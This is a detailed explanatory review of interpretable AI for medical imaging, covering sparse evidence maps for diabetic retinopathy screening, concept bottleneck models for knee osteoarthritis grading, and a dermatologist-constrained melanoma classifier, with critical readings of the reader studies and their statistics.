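To show the map to clinicians, the 2025 team drew boxes around the highest-scoring patches, up to 12 per image. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 test images, and the team counted how many boxes contained one. For the sparse BagNet, the paper reports 96.0% in its text but 94.1% in its table, and doesn't explain the difference. Boxes from Guided Backpropagation, a post hoc method applied to the ResNet, contained a lesion 65.6% of the time. On five external collections, the share of boxes containing a lesion ranged from 65.6% to 96.5% for the sparse BagNet and from 0% to 33.6% for Guided Backpropagation.

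The sparse maps' advantage is large, but Guided Backpropagation, the post hoc method, was more precise when Berens compared the three most highlighted regions in each retinal image.

The figure of 94% or 96% also depends on a generous standard. The 2025 team combined the markings of all three ophthalmologists, who often disagreed, so a box counted as correct even if only one of them had marked a lesion in it. Precision was 78.3% for mild disease and 97.0% for moderate disease. In mild cases, where clinicians most need help, more than one box in five had no marked lesion, though the team calls the difference minor. The team didn't measure how many lesions the boxes missed, since a diagnosis doesn't require finding every lesion.

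Clinicians can't necessarily tell from accurate boxes that a prediction is wrong. Two clinicians examined 30 images that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. Most boxes contained real signs of retinopathy, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Some contained harmless specks inside the eye. In some cases the clinicians disagreed about whether the eye was diseased, so the reference label may have been wrong instead of the prediction. A clinician who checks such a box will find something suspicious in it and may accept the prediction.

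### The reader study

Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience took part in the reader study. Three of them were authors of the paper and had marked the lesions. The ophthalmologists judged images unaided in one task, with the network's prediction and confidence in another, and with the prediction, confidence and boxes in a third. Each task had 20 healthy images, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The team selected the images so that the network's accuracy was 75% in each group of 20.

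| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate disease (calculated from the rest) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The six readers made 360 decisions in each task. They got 220 right unaided, 273 with the prediction and 283 with the boxes, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. If they had agreed with the network every time, they would have got 270 right.

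According to the paper's abstract, highlighting the regions improved accuracy for difficult decisions. For mild disease, accuracy rose significantly between the unaided task and the task with boxes (p = 0.0003), but that comparison combines the effects of the prediction and the boxes. Accuracy was 61.7% with the prediction alone and 73.3% with the boxes added. This difference was not significant (p = 0.13), so it could be a real benefit or chance. The paper's introduction gives the improvement for mild disease as 17.5%, but that figure matches the rise for all images, and the rise for mild disease alone was 25 percentage points.

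Even with boxes, readers' accuracy for mild disease was slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the network. The boxes may have helped them see lesions they would have missed, or only led them to follow the network's predictions more often. Either would raise accuracy in this study, because the network was usually right.

Other weaknesses also make the comparison between tasks uncertain. Practice and fatigue may have affected the results, as is usual in a three-stage study. The team doesn't report whether the tasks used the same images, so readers may have remembered some from an earlier task, or one task may have had easier images. The statistical analysis treats all 360 decisions as independent, although only six people made them, so the p values are unreliable.

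The readers' confidence in their own diagnoses did not change significantly. The team did not measure the readers' trust in the network.

### Whether the network's errors did harm

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions, in contrast to earlier studies of clinical AI. They base this on finding no significant difference in accuracy between the three tasks for the images the network got wrong.

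Each task had only 15 such images, so the six readers made 90 decisions on them. If the readers were right about half of the time, the 95% confidence interval for a change between two tasks would extend about 15 percentage points in each direction. Accuracy could then fall from 50% to 36% without the test detecting it. The real uncertainty is larger, because all six readers could misread the same difficult image. The study therefore does not establish whether the errors did substantial harm.

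The network missed the disease in ten of the 15 images and gave a false alarm in the other five. Boxes around harmless spots could help a reader reject a false alarm, while a lack of boxes around real lesions could lead her to miss the disease. These effects could cancel out in the combined figure, although a missed case is usually the worse mistake in screening.

The paper reports that adding the boxes improved accuracy on images the network got right, with a p value below 0.0001. But the boxes added only ten correct decisions overall, and accuracy hardly changed on images the network got wrong, so they can have added only about a dozen correct decisions among the 270 on images it got right. That is too few for such a low p value, which may be a copying error.

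The paper doesn't report how often readers changed a correct diagnosis to the network's wrong one, so it can't show whether they over-relied on the network. Measuring that would require many more wrong predictions, especially missed cases.

### Whether faster reading is safe

The boxes had their clearest effect on speed. They cut the average time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds (26%), whereas the prediction alone saved no time. At that rate, a clinic that photographs both eyes of 100 patients would save 14 minutes.

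The boxes probably save time because readers no longer have to search the whole retina for tiny dots. Twelve boxes cover only about 6% of the retina in the photograph. But if the network misses important lesions, a reader who looks only inside the boxes will miss them too. Readers were also faster with boxes when the network was wrong (p = 0.003). Overall accuracy didn't fall, but the main danger is in the ten images per task where the network missed the disease, and the paper gives no separate results for them.

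In an earlier experiment with post hoc heat maps, assistance instead slowed readers down. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal images unaided, with a model's grades, or with grades and a heat map. Nale (2018), covering a conference talk on this research, reports that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image. Ophthalmology 360's summary gives sensitivity for moderate or worse disease as 79% unaided, 88% with grades, and 89% with grades and a heat map. So in both experiments, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* adds that assistance made readers less accurate for patients without retinopathy.

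Boxes may be quicker to check than heat maps, and a yes-or-no decision is simpler than choosing among five grades. Practice could also explain part of the difference, since readers in the earlier experiment became faster over time, most of all with the heat map. If Djoumessi's readers used the boxes last, they had the most practice by then. But practice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because these readers were no faster with the prediction than without it.

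*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a tool that circles suspicious regions only when it predicts retinopathy, because heat maps had slowed readers down. This saves time on healthy eyes, but when the tool misses retinopathy, it gives the reader no help finding the lesions.

A safety test would have to resemble real screening more closely. In the 2025 reader study, two thirds of the images showed disease, compared with 26% in the full test set. When most eyes are healthy and the network is right nine times in ten, readers may check the images less carefully than they did in the study. The team recommends prospective studies in clinics. *Interpretable AI for Safer and Faster Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) lists the tool as still looking for funding and customers.

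### Disease that is larger than a patch

Small patches suit early retinopathy because a microaneurysm fits inside one. More advanced disease can cover large parts of the retina. When the 2023 team trained their networks to predict all five grades, overall accuracy was 85.0% for the sparse BagNet and 86.4% for the BagNet without the penalty. For advanced disease, however, the difference was much greater:

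| True grade | Correctly graded without penalty | Correctly graded with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (3) | 52% | 0% |
| Proliferative (4) | 43% | 22% |

The sparse BagNet graded 95% of severe cases as moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues think this was probably because they hadn't designed it to detect the larger lesions of severe disease. But both networks used patches of the same size, so the penalty must also have contributed. Severe cases made up only 3% of the images, so recognising them would have reduced the average prediction loss only slightly, perhaps by less than the extra patch scores would have increased the penalty.

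In a screening programme that refers everyone with moderate or worse disease, most of these patients would still see a specialist. They might wait too long, though, if the clinic used the predicted grade to decide who was urgent. The reader study included no images of severe or proliferative disease, so it gives no evidence about how clinicians would respond to the boxes in such cases.

Developers can change the penalty or the patch size to suit the disease. Berens describes a ridge penalty as an alternative for large areas of disease, because it shrinks scores without forcing them to zero. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds an attention mechanism, which lets the network combine information from distant parts of the image. In tests of the maps, the version with small patches did best for diabetic retinopathy, but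 a version that draws on larger areas did better for grading macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The 2025 team considers prototype networks, another alternative, hard to use for diseases with many small, scattered lesions.

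## Knee X-ray grading through findings a clinician can correct

The sparse evidence map for retinal photographs shows an ophthalmologist where the signs of disease are, but it doesn't name them. A concept bottleneck names the clinical findings (called concepts) from which it predicts the outcome. A clinician who disagrees with a finding can change it and see the new prediction.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and its usual form, with X-rays of arthritic knees as the medical example. Researchers had used the idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh's team showed that a modern network with a bottleneck could compete with ordinary networks on accuracy, and they were the first to study what happens when someone corrects the findings.

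### From the X-ray to the grade

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded every knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe). The team merged the two lowest grades because the data on findings weren't enough to tell them apart, so the model's scale runs from 0 to 3.

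The model has two steps. In the image step, a ResNet-18 network turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one for each finding. The findings are narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs, and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone), each at several places in the joint. In the grade step, a small network computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. The Initiative had recorded eight more findings, such as cysts, but at least 95% of the training X-rays showed no sign of them, and including them made the grades less accurate.

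Here is a simplified case with three findings and a grade step that only multiplies and adds. The image step has misread a clearly narrowed joint space as almost normal:

| Finding | Weight | Model's value | Adds to grade | Corrected value | Adds to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-space narrowing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Sclerosis | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
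| Grade | | | 0.96 | | 1.92 |

The radiologist sees "narrowing: 0.4", looks at the joint and changes the value to 2. The grade rises from about 1 to about 2, or from mild to moderate arthritis. If she made the same change to a knee with a normal joint space, the grade would be wrong by just as much, because nothing in the grade step checks whether a correction is right.

### Three ways to train the two steps

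Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, the image step learns to predict the radiologists' findings, and the grade step learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' findings. The two steps meet only when the model is finished. In sequential training, the image step learns first, and the grade step then learns from the image step's predictions, with all their errors. In joint training, both steps learn together by minimising

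grade loss + λ × (sum of the losses for the ten findings)

The second term corresponds to the distance from human explanations in the general objective for explanation supervision. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose ten numbers need not mean anything. The team set λ to 1 for the knee X-rays.

Whether the grade step is trained sequentially or independently affects how well the model responds to corrections. Suppose the image step always reports three quarters of the true narrowing, and each point of true narrowing should add 0.6 to the grade. A sequentially trained grade step learns a weight of 0.8 to compensate, while an independently trained one uses 0.6. For a knee with a true narrowing of 2, the image step reports 1.5, so the sequential model correctly adds 1.2 and the independent model adds only 0.9. If a radiologist corrects the value to 2, the independent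 model correctly adds 1.2, but the sequential model still uses a weight of 0.8 and adds 1.6.

Koh's team found this pattern in the real models. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but the best of the three when all ten findings were corrected.

### Accuracy against an unconstrained network

The team measured root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and true values. The error is in points on the 0-to-3 scale for the grade and in standard deviations for the findings, so always predicting a finding's average would give an error of about 1.

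| Model | Error in grade | Error in findings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Network with findings as extra training targets | 0.425 | not given |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the knees, and the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard network. Part of their advantage probably came from training on ten findings per knee as well as the grades, which were the standard network's only labels. An unrestricted network given the same findings as extra targets had an error of 0.425, too close to the 0.418 of the sequential and joint models to separate them. The extra labels were still valuable, because a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of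 it.

The standard network's error for the findings comes from a post hoc method, which uses a linear formula to estimate each finding from the network's internal signals. This method had clearly higher error than the bottlenecks, so developers who want a model to report findings get better results by training it to predict them.

Results on a second task, naming bird species from photographs, were less favourable. The bottlenecks got between 19.9% and 24.3% of the birds wrong, against 17.5% for the standard network. The team then created a shortcut by pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training, and changed the backgrounds for the test. The bottlenecks got 48% to 50% wrong on this test, against 63% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues caution that this kind of protection depends on the choice of findings and on what changes between training and use.

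### Where the corrections came from

Correcting only two findings cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any difference between the training methods. The corrections were made by a program, which the researchers call an oracle, and not by a clinician. The program replaced the model's values with the labels in the dataset. It replaced the same findings for every knee, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays.

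The labels weren't perfect. Two radiologists read the narrowing and settled some disagreements with a third, but a single radiologist read each of the other findings. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only human studies could show this.

A radiologist at work would probably produce a smaller gain than the oracle did. She would sometimes leave a wrong value alone or change a right one. She might also disagree with the Initiative's readers about what counts as a bone spur, while the oracle always agreed with them. If the same reader judged both the findings and the grade, one mistake could affect both, and changing the model's finding to match the reader's mistaken one would move the model closer to the reader's mistaken grade.

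The oracle's corrections also used information that isn't in the X-ray. The Initiative assessed spurs and sclerosis only in people who had a Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros. If the model reports a small spur in one of these unassessed patients, the oracle changes it to zero because radiologists never gave either knee a grade of 2 or more, even at later visits. A radiologist reading the same X-ray might see a small spur and leave the value as it is. Koh and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from such cases.

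The knee grade also suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use these same findings to assign it. But a radiologist who has checked the findings could grade the knee herself. The team expects corrections to be most useful where people recognise the findings more easily than the outcome. A birdwatcher, for example, may see the colour of a wing but not know the species.

### Findings that carry extra information

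A bottleneck is meant to limit the grade step to the ten findings. But each finding is a number with many decimal places, and the model can learn during training to encode other information in those decimals, which researchers call concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team helps it predict that a person is male.

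Cysts could leak in this way in a knee model, since they aren't among the ten findings. Suppose a knee with cysts deserves a grade one point higher than its other findings suggest. Joint training could make the image step output a spur value of 0.2 for knees with cysts but no spurs, and 0 for knees with neither. The grade step could then learn to add a full point at 0.2. If a radiologist reads 0.2 as "probably no spur" and enters 0 to confirm this, the grade falls by a point and is now wrong, even though her correction is accurate. The model's stated reasons were also incomplete before her correction, because cysts had raised the grade but weren't listed.

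How much leakage joint training allows depends on λ. If distorting the findings adds 0.05 to their loss and takes 0.01 off the grade loss, the distortion raises the total loss when λ is 1 but lowers it when λ is 0.01. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with a λ of 0.01, and replacing its findings with the true ones slightly increased its error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee X-ray and bird datasets, also warns that its results depend heavily on λ.

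Checking whether the findings are accurate won't rule out leakage. In the cyst example, 0.2 rounds to the correct answer. Researchers have proposed other tests:

- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the best that any model could achieve from the true findings. If the true findings allow 80% and the model reaches 85%, at least five points came from something else. A model below the limit could still leak, and outside artificial datasets developers can only estimate the limit.
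- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the findings by how strongly they correlate with the outcome and starts with the weakest. It trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's values. If the second predicts the outcome better, the model's values contain extra information.
- *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two published measures. One is how much more a predicted finding reveals about the outcome than the true finding does, and the other is how much more two predicted findings reveal about each other.

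An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on the first of these last two measures, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108, each in a single training run. An energy-based version scored only 0.002, but *Measuring What Matters* explains that this version predicts the outcome from the image and bypasses the findings. A model can therefore score low because its findings play no part in the prediction and so leak nothing, which is worse for a clinician who wants to know the reasons for a prediction.

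### Remedies and their costs

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The grade step is trained only on the radiologists' values, so it never learns to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the model's predicted values. In Koh's experiment, the error without corrections was slightly larger with independent training, at 0.435 against 0.418.

Developers can also round every finding to yes or no before the grade step receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" bottlenecks as an ad hoc way to limit the information. Rounding removes the 0.2 in the cyst example, but it also removes real uncertainty about a finding, so a doubtful spur counts the same as an obvious one.

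Another approach adds a side channel from the image to the outcome to carry information missing from the list of findings. This can restore accuracy, but the clinician can't inspect or correct what passes through the channel. Koh and colleagues point out that it may also carry the finding she has just corrected, so the model may still use a bone spur after she deletes it. Concept embedding models, which represent each finding by a list of numbers instead of one, were another attempt to regain accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that they tend to increase leakage.

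Some researchers regard leakage as harmless if corrections still work. In their view, two conditions matter. The side channel should hold everything useful that the findings leave out, and the information about each finding should stay in that finding's own value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that this isn't enough. They define the harm from correcting a set of findings as

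harm = average loss after the correction − average loss before it

and prove that it can be as large as one likes even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The proof constructs an artificial case, so it shows that such harm is possible and leaves open how common it is.

### Correcting some findings and leaving others

A busy radiologist will correct only one or two of the ten findings, so Verghese and colleagues distinguish the harm from correcting every finding from the harm from correcting only some. Partial corrections can make the grade less accurate even without leakage, because errors in the findings sometimes cancel out. For example, under the weights in the earlier table, a knee with true values of 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, and no sclerosis, has a grade of 1.7. If the model reports narrowing as 1 and spurs as 2, the grade is 1.6, an error of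 0.1. If a radiologist then corrects only the narrowing, the grade rises to 2.2 and the error grows to 0.5.

*TRACE* (2026) found this problem in a medical model that judges from a series of brain scans whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. When an oracle corrected the most influential findings first, performance rose sharply over about five corrections and then levelled off. When it corrected findings in random order, performance fell below the uncorrected model's after more than two corrections. Many of the findings depend on each other. Suppose a tumour has grown from 400 to 520 square millimetres but the model measures it at 420. Correcting only the area leaves the model with an area of 520 and a growth of 5%, which contradict each other.

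To prevent such harm, developers can add the effect of corrections to the training objective. One existing term is the loss after every finding has been corrected. Verghese's team found that it reduces the harm from full corrections but doesn't reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They added a second term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more finding increases the loss. Together, the two terms made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, and the team reports no drop in accuracy for either the findings or the outcomes. Harm was greater when the list of findings was less complete, so developers have more reason to test partial corrections when outcomes depend on more than a few visible signs.

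### Other medical models

A 2025 comment in *Nature* proposed concept-based models for decisions about cancer. Researchers have built such models for several kinds of cancer imaging, and *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) lists others for appendicitis and breast ultrasound. Most tests of corrections still use an oracle, which supplies the correct concept labels, rather than a clinician.

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), an oracle corrected only the findings that the model had got wrong. This raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules, so the benefit of perfect corrections varied more than tenfold between tasks. The oracle knew in advance which findings were wrong, a limitation stated in the paper, which recommends tests in which radiologists choose what to review. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced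 interpretability and trust* simulated a clinician by replacing every finding for a skin lesion with the true one, which improved diagnosis on all its datasets.

*NeRD* (2026) reports a "clinician intervention" experiment, also on skin lesions, but the corrections came from the dataset's annotations. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%. The researchers corrected findings only in the 73 cases where both the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, so a correction could never make a right diagnosis wrong. Clinicians couldn't select cases this way, because they don't know which diagnoses are wrong. The percentages fit a test set of 395 images. If that is the size, the corrections fixed 20 of the 73 diagnoses, and the other 53 stayed wrong even with the right findings.

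### When doctors made the corrections

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) let doctors make the corrections themselves. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The doctors had a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, based on 22 findings such as "plaque" and "scale". They could move a slider for each finding to update the model's diagnosis. Half of the doctors also saw saliency maps. The model was 88% accurate on its full test set but only 70% accurate on the images in the study.

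Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes to 32 of the 120 cases. Roughly half looked like corrections, in which a doctor moved a finding once, to clearly present or clearly absent. The others looked more like experiments to see how the model would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changed the model's diagnosis.

The doctors mostly made the findings more accurate or left them about as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the findings differently than doctors would. Getting from corrected findings to a better diagnosis looks easy in the oracle experiments on knees because the findings there largely define the grade, while a skin lesion's malignancy depends on more than the 22 descriptive terms.

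Doctors who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate in their own diagnoses either. They were right in 55 of 70 diagnoses (78.6%), compared with 39 of 50 (78.0%) for those who didn't use them (p = 0.46). With so few doctors, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The doctors also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in skill or interest. The study can't show whether the model itself helped the doctors, because none of them diagnosed the images without it.

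Furby's team also compared how often doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis. They agreed in 82% of the cases where they left the sliders alone and in 66% of the cases where they moved them. Since the model was right 70% of the time, the researchers suggest that using the sliders helped doctors calibrate their trust and that doctors who didn't use them trusted the model too much. A simpler explanation is that doctors moved the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show calibrated trust, because a doctor who rejects three of the model's seven right answers and accepts all three wrong ones would agree with it 70% of the time too.

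The same researchers ran a larger experiment in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck. Its findings were facts about the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. One version of the model often misidentified aces and sevens because it had been trained on cards of a different design. Among players who had this version with sliders but no saliency maps, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. With the accurate version, the figures were 84% for slider users and 87% for non-users. Across all players who had sliders, the difference between users and non-users wasn't significant (p = 0.195). If the pattern is real, corrections help when the model gets something wrong that its user can see plainly. Radiologists often can't be as sure about a small bone spur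 as a player can be about a seven.

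## A melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' reasons

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, but an early melanoma can look much like an ordinary mole, or nevus. Dermatologists tell them apart using a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. They look for characteristics such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network to name these characteristics and mark where it found them, then tested it with 116 clinicians. A 2025 study from the same group tracked the eye movements of dermatologists who used a revised version.

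The skin model in Furby's experiment seemed to weight its findings differently than doctors would. Chanda's 2024 network avoids this problem by deriving the diagnosis from the characteristics with a fixed rule, similar to one dermatologists already know.

### Labelling 3,611 images

The images came from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic photographs. The team used all 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. These images showed 1,981 lesions. Fourteen dermatologists explained the diagnoses by choosing characteristics from a fixed list of ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus, and outlining where each one appeared. One dermatologist labelled every image and the other 13 labelled 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had labels from at least two people. The team kept any characteristic that at least one dermatologist had chosen.

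The paper doesn't report how long the labelling took. In the reader study, the team told clinicians to allow up to 30 minutes to diagnose 15 images and explain their diagnoses in the same way. At two minutes per image, the dermatologist who labelled everything would have needed about 120 hours, and the other 13 at least 87 hours between them. Training an ordinary network requires only the diagnoses, which the collection already included.

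The team told the dermatologists each diagnosis so that mistaken diagnoses wouldn't lead to wrong labels. But a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find signs of melanoma that she would otherwise have dismissed. Spending more hours on labelling would not fix this weakness.

One annotator also described most of the nevi as "melanoma simulators", harmless moles that look like melanomas. Because the team kept every label that any annotator chose, the other dermatologists couldn't outvote this one, and "melanoma simulator" became the network's most common explanation for a nevus. Many clinicians in the reader study disagreed with this explanation. It is also a poor one, because a doctor can't use it to distinguish the mole from a melanoma.

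Dermatologists often choose different reasons for the same lesion. In the reader study, the team scored the overlap between the characteristics chosen by pairs of clinicians, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). Two people who each choose two characteristics and share one of them score 0.5. The average was 0.28. The network's average score with the clinicians was 0.27, so its reasons matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

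### The rule and the attention loss

The network is a ResNet-50 that estimates the probability of each characteristic. If it detects two or more signs of melanoma, the diagnosis is melanoma; otherwise it is nevus. The team chose this threshold because it best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Dermatologists' seven-point checklist also requires at least two signs at its usual cut-off.

Suppose the network finds grey patterns and black dots near the edge of a lesion, and therefore diagnoses melanoma. If a dermatologist decides that the dots are dirt, only one sign remains and the rule changes the diagnosis to nevus. Because the rule isn't learned, it can't exploit hidden information, which causes leakage in some concept bottlenecks. The dermatologist still can't see how the network recognised the dots in the pixels.

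To make that step easier to check, the team trained the network's heat maps to match the dermatologists' outlines. Training minimises

1 × (loss for the characteristics) + 10 × (attention loss)

The loss for the characteristics is low when the network gives high probabilities to the ones the dermatologists chose and low probabilities to the rest. The attention loss is

(1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1/C) × Σⱼ 2AᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / (Aᵢⱼ + Hᵢⱼ)]

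N is the number of images and C is the number of characteristics. For image i and characteristic j, A is the network's Grad-CAM heat map and H is the region that the dermatologists outlined. The fraction is the Dice overlap, a standard measure of how well two regions match. It is twice the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps, divided by the sum of all the values in both maps. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The loss for each image is 1 minus its average overlap across all the characteristics, and the total loss is the average over all the images.

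Here is an image with only four pixels, where the dermatologists outlined the first two:

| Pixel | Dermatologists' outline | Heat map A | Heat map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dice overlap | | 0.78 | 0.11 |

For heat map A, the overlap is 2 × 1.4 / (1.6 + 2), or 0.78. If C is 18, the number of characteristics on the list, replacing map B with map A lowers the attention loss for this image by 0.67/18, or 0.037. The attention loss has a weight of 10, so the total loss falls by 0.37. The gradient penalties for chest X-rays only discouraged networks from using forbidden areas, whereas this loss also rewards a network for using the outlined ones.

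When a characteristic is absent, the team sets H to zero everywhere. The fraction in the published formula is then zero for any map that highlights anything, so the loss doesn't discourage the network from highlighting an absent characteristic. Adding a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction would fix this, because the overlap would then be highest for an empty map. The team uses such a constant when measuring overlap after training, but the formula for the training loss doesn't include one.

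### Accuracy and heat maps

The constrained network had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 81% (95% confidence interval 75.6% to 86.3%), compared with 80% (74.4% to 85.4%) for a ResNet-50 trained only on diagnoses. The team compared the two approaches in eight network designs in total, and the constrained version did better in six.

Chanda and colleagues write that they refute the idea of a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but their results are too imprecise to rule out a real difference of several points in either direction. The constrained network also had the advantage of extra labels, as the knee bottlenecks did. The team does acknowledge that a network trained to use dermatologists' signs may miss useful patterns that dermatologists don't know about.

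The constrained network's heat maps had an average overlap of 0.48 with the regions clinicians marked in the reader study, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary network. Its maps were also on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Because misleading objects such as rulers and ink marks usually lie outside the lesion, the team concludes that the ordinary network had learned more false associations.

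This doesn't necessarily follow. The team used Grad-CAM both to train the network and to check it, and maps can improve while predictions remain poor, as in Viviano's experiments. A more direct test would compare how often each network misdiagnoses lesions with and without ink marks.

### The study with 116 clinicians

The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one nurse consultant. Each judged 15 images (seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat). They first diagnosed the images unaided and explained their diagnoses. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order with the network's diagnoses. After at least two more weeks, they saw them again with its explanations as well. The researchers didn't tell them the images were the same.

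The dermatologists who advised on the design disliked coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion, so the team drew a polygon around the most important area for each characteristic and named the characteristic in words. The display included only characteristics with a probability above 70%, or the most probable one if none passed that threshold. A clinician could therefore see a melanoma diagnosis supported by only one characteristic, although the rule requires two, and couldn't check the other.

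| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the network | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The predictions raised accuracy by about six points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not significant (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same.

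Clinicians agreed with the network significantly more often when they saw explanations (P = 0.009). The increase was larger for wrong predictions, at 4.8 points, but this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9, P = 0.126) because each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions. If the network was right for 81% of the images, agreement with its correct predictions must have risen by about 1.8 points. Clinicians' accuracy would then have risen by 1.8 points on those images and fallen by 4.8 points on the rest. The net gain would be about half a point, which would explain why accuracy improved so little even though agreement increased.

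Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy of any group with predictions alone, but their accuracy dropped the most when the explanations appeared. They may not have known the terms well enough to judge whether the network had applied them correctly. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the effects of explanations in dermatology depend on the user's expertise.

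### How much trust rose

In both aided stages, clinicians rated their trust in the network's decision and their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10 for every image. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%.

The increases are much smaller when calculated from the average ratings in the same paper. Trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The figures probably differ because the team calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged those percentages. If one clinician's trust doubles from 2 to 4 and another's halves from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though average trust stays at 3.

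Both increases were statistically significant (P < 0.0001). However, the tests treat the 1,714 ratings as independent, although they came from only 116 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why this isn't calibrated trust

The paper compares clinicians' trust in confident predictions, for which the network found strong evidence of at least one characteristic, with their trust in uncertain ones, for which it didn't. Clinicians saw this information on the screen, but their average trust was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The paper doesn't compare trust in right and wrong predictions, which would directly test whether trust was calibrated.

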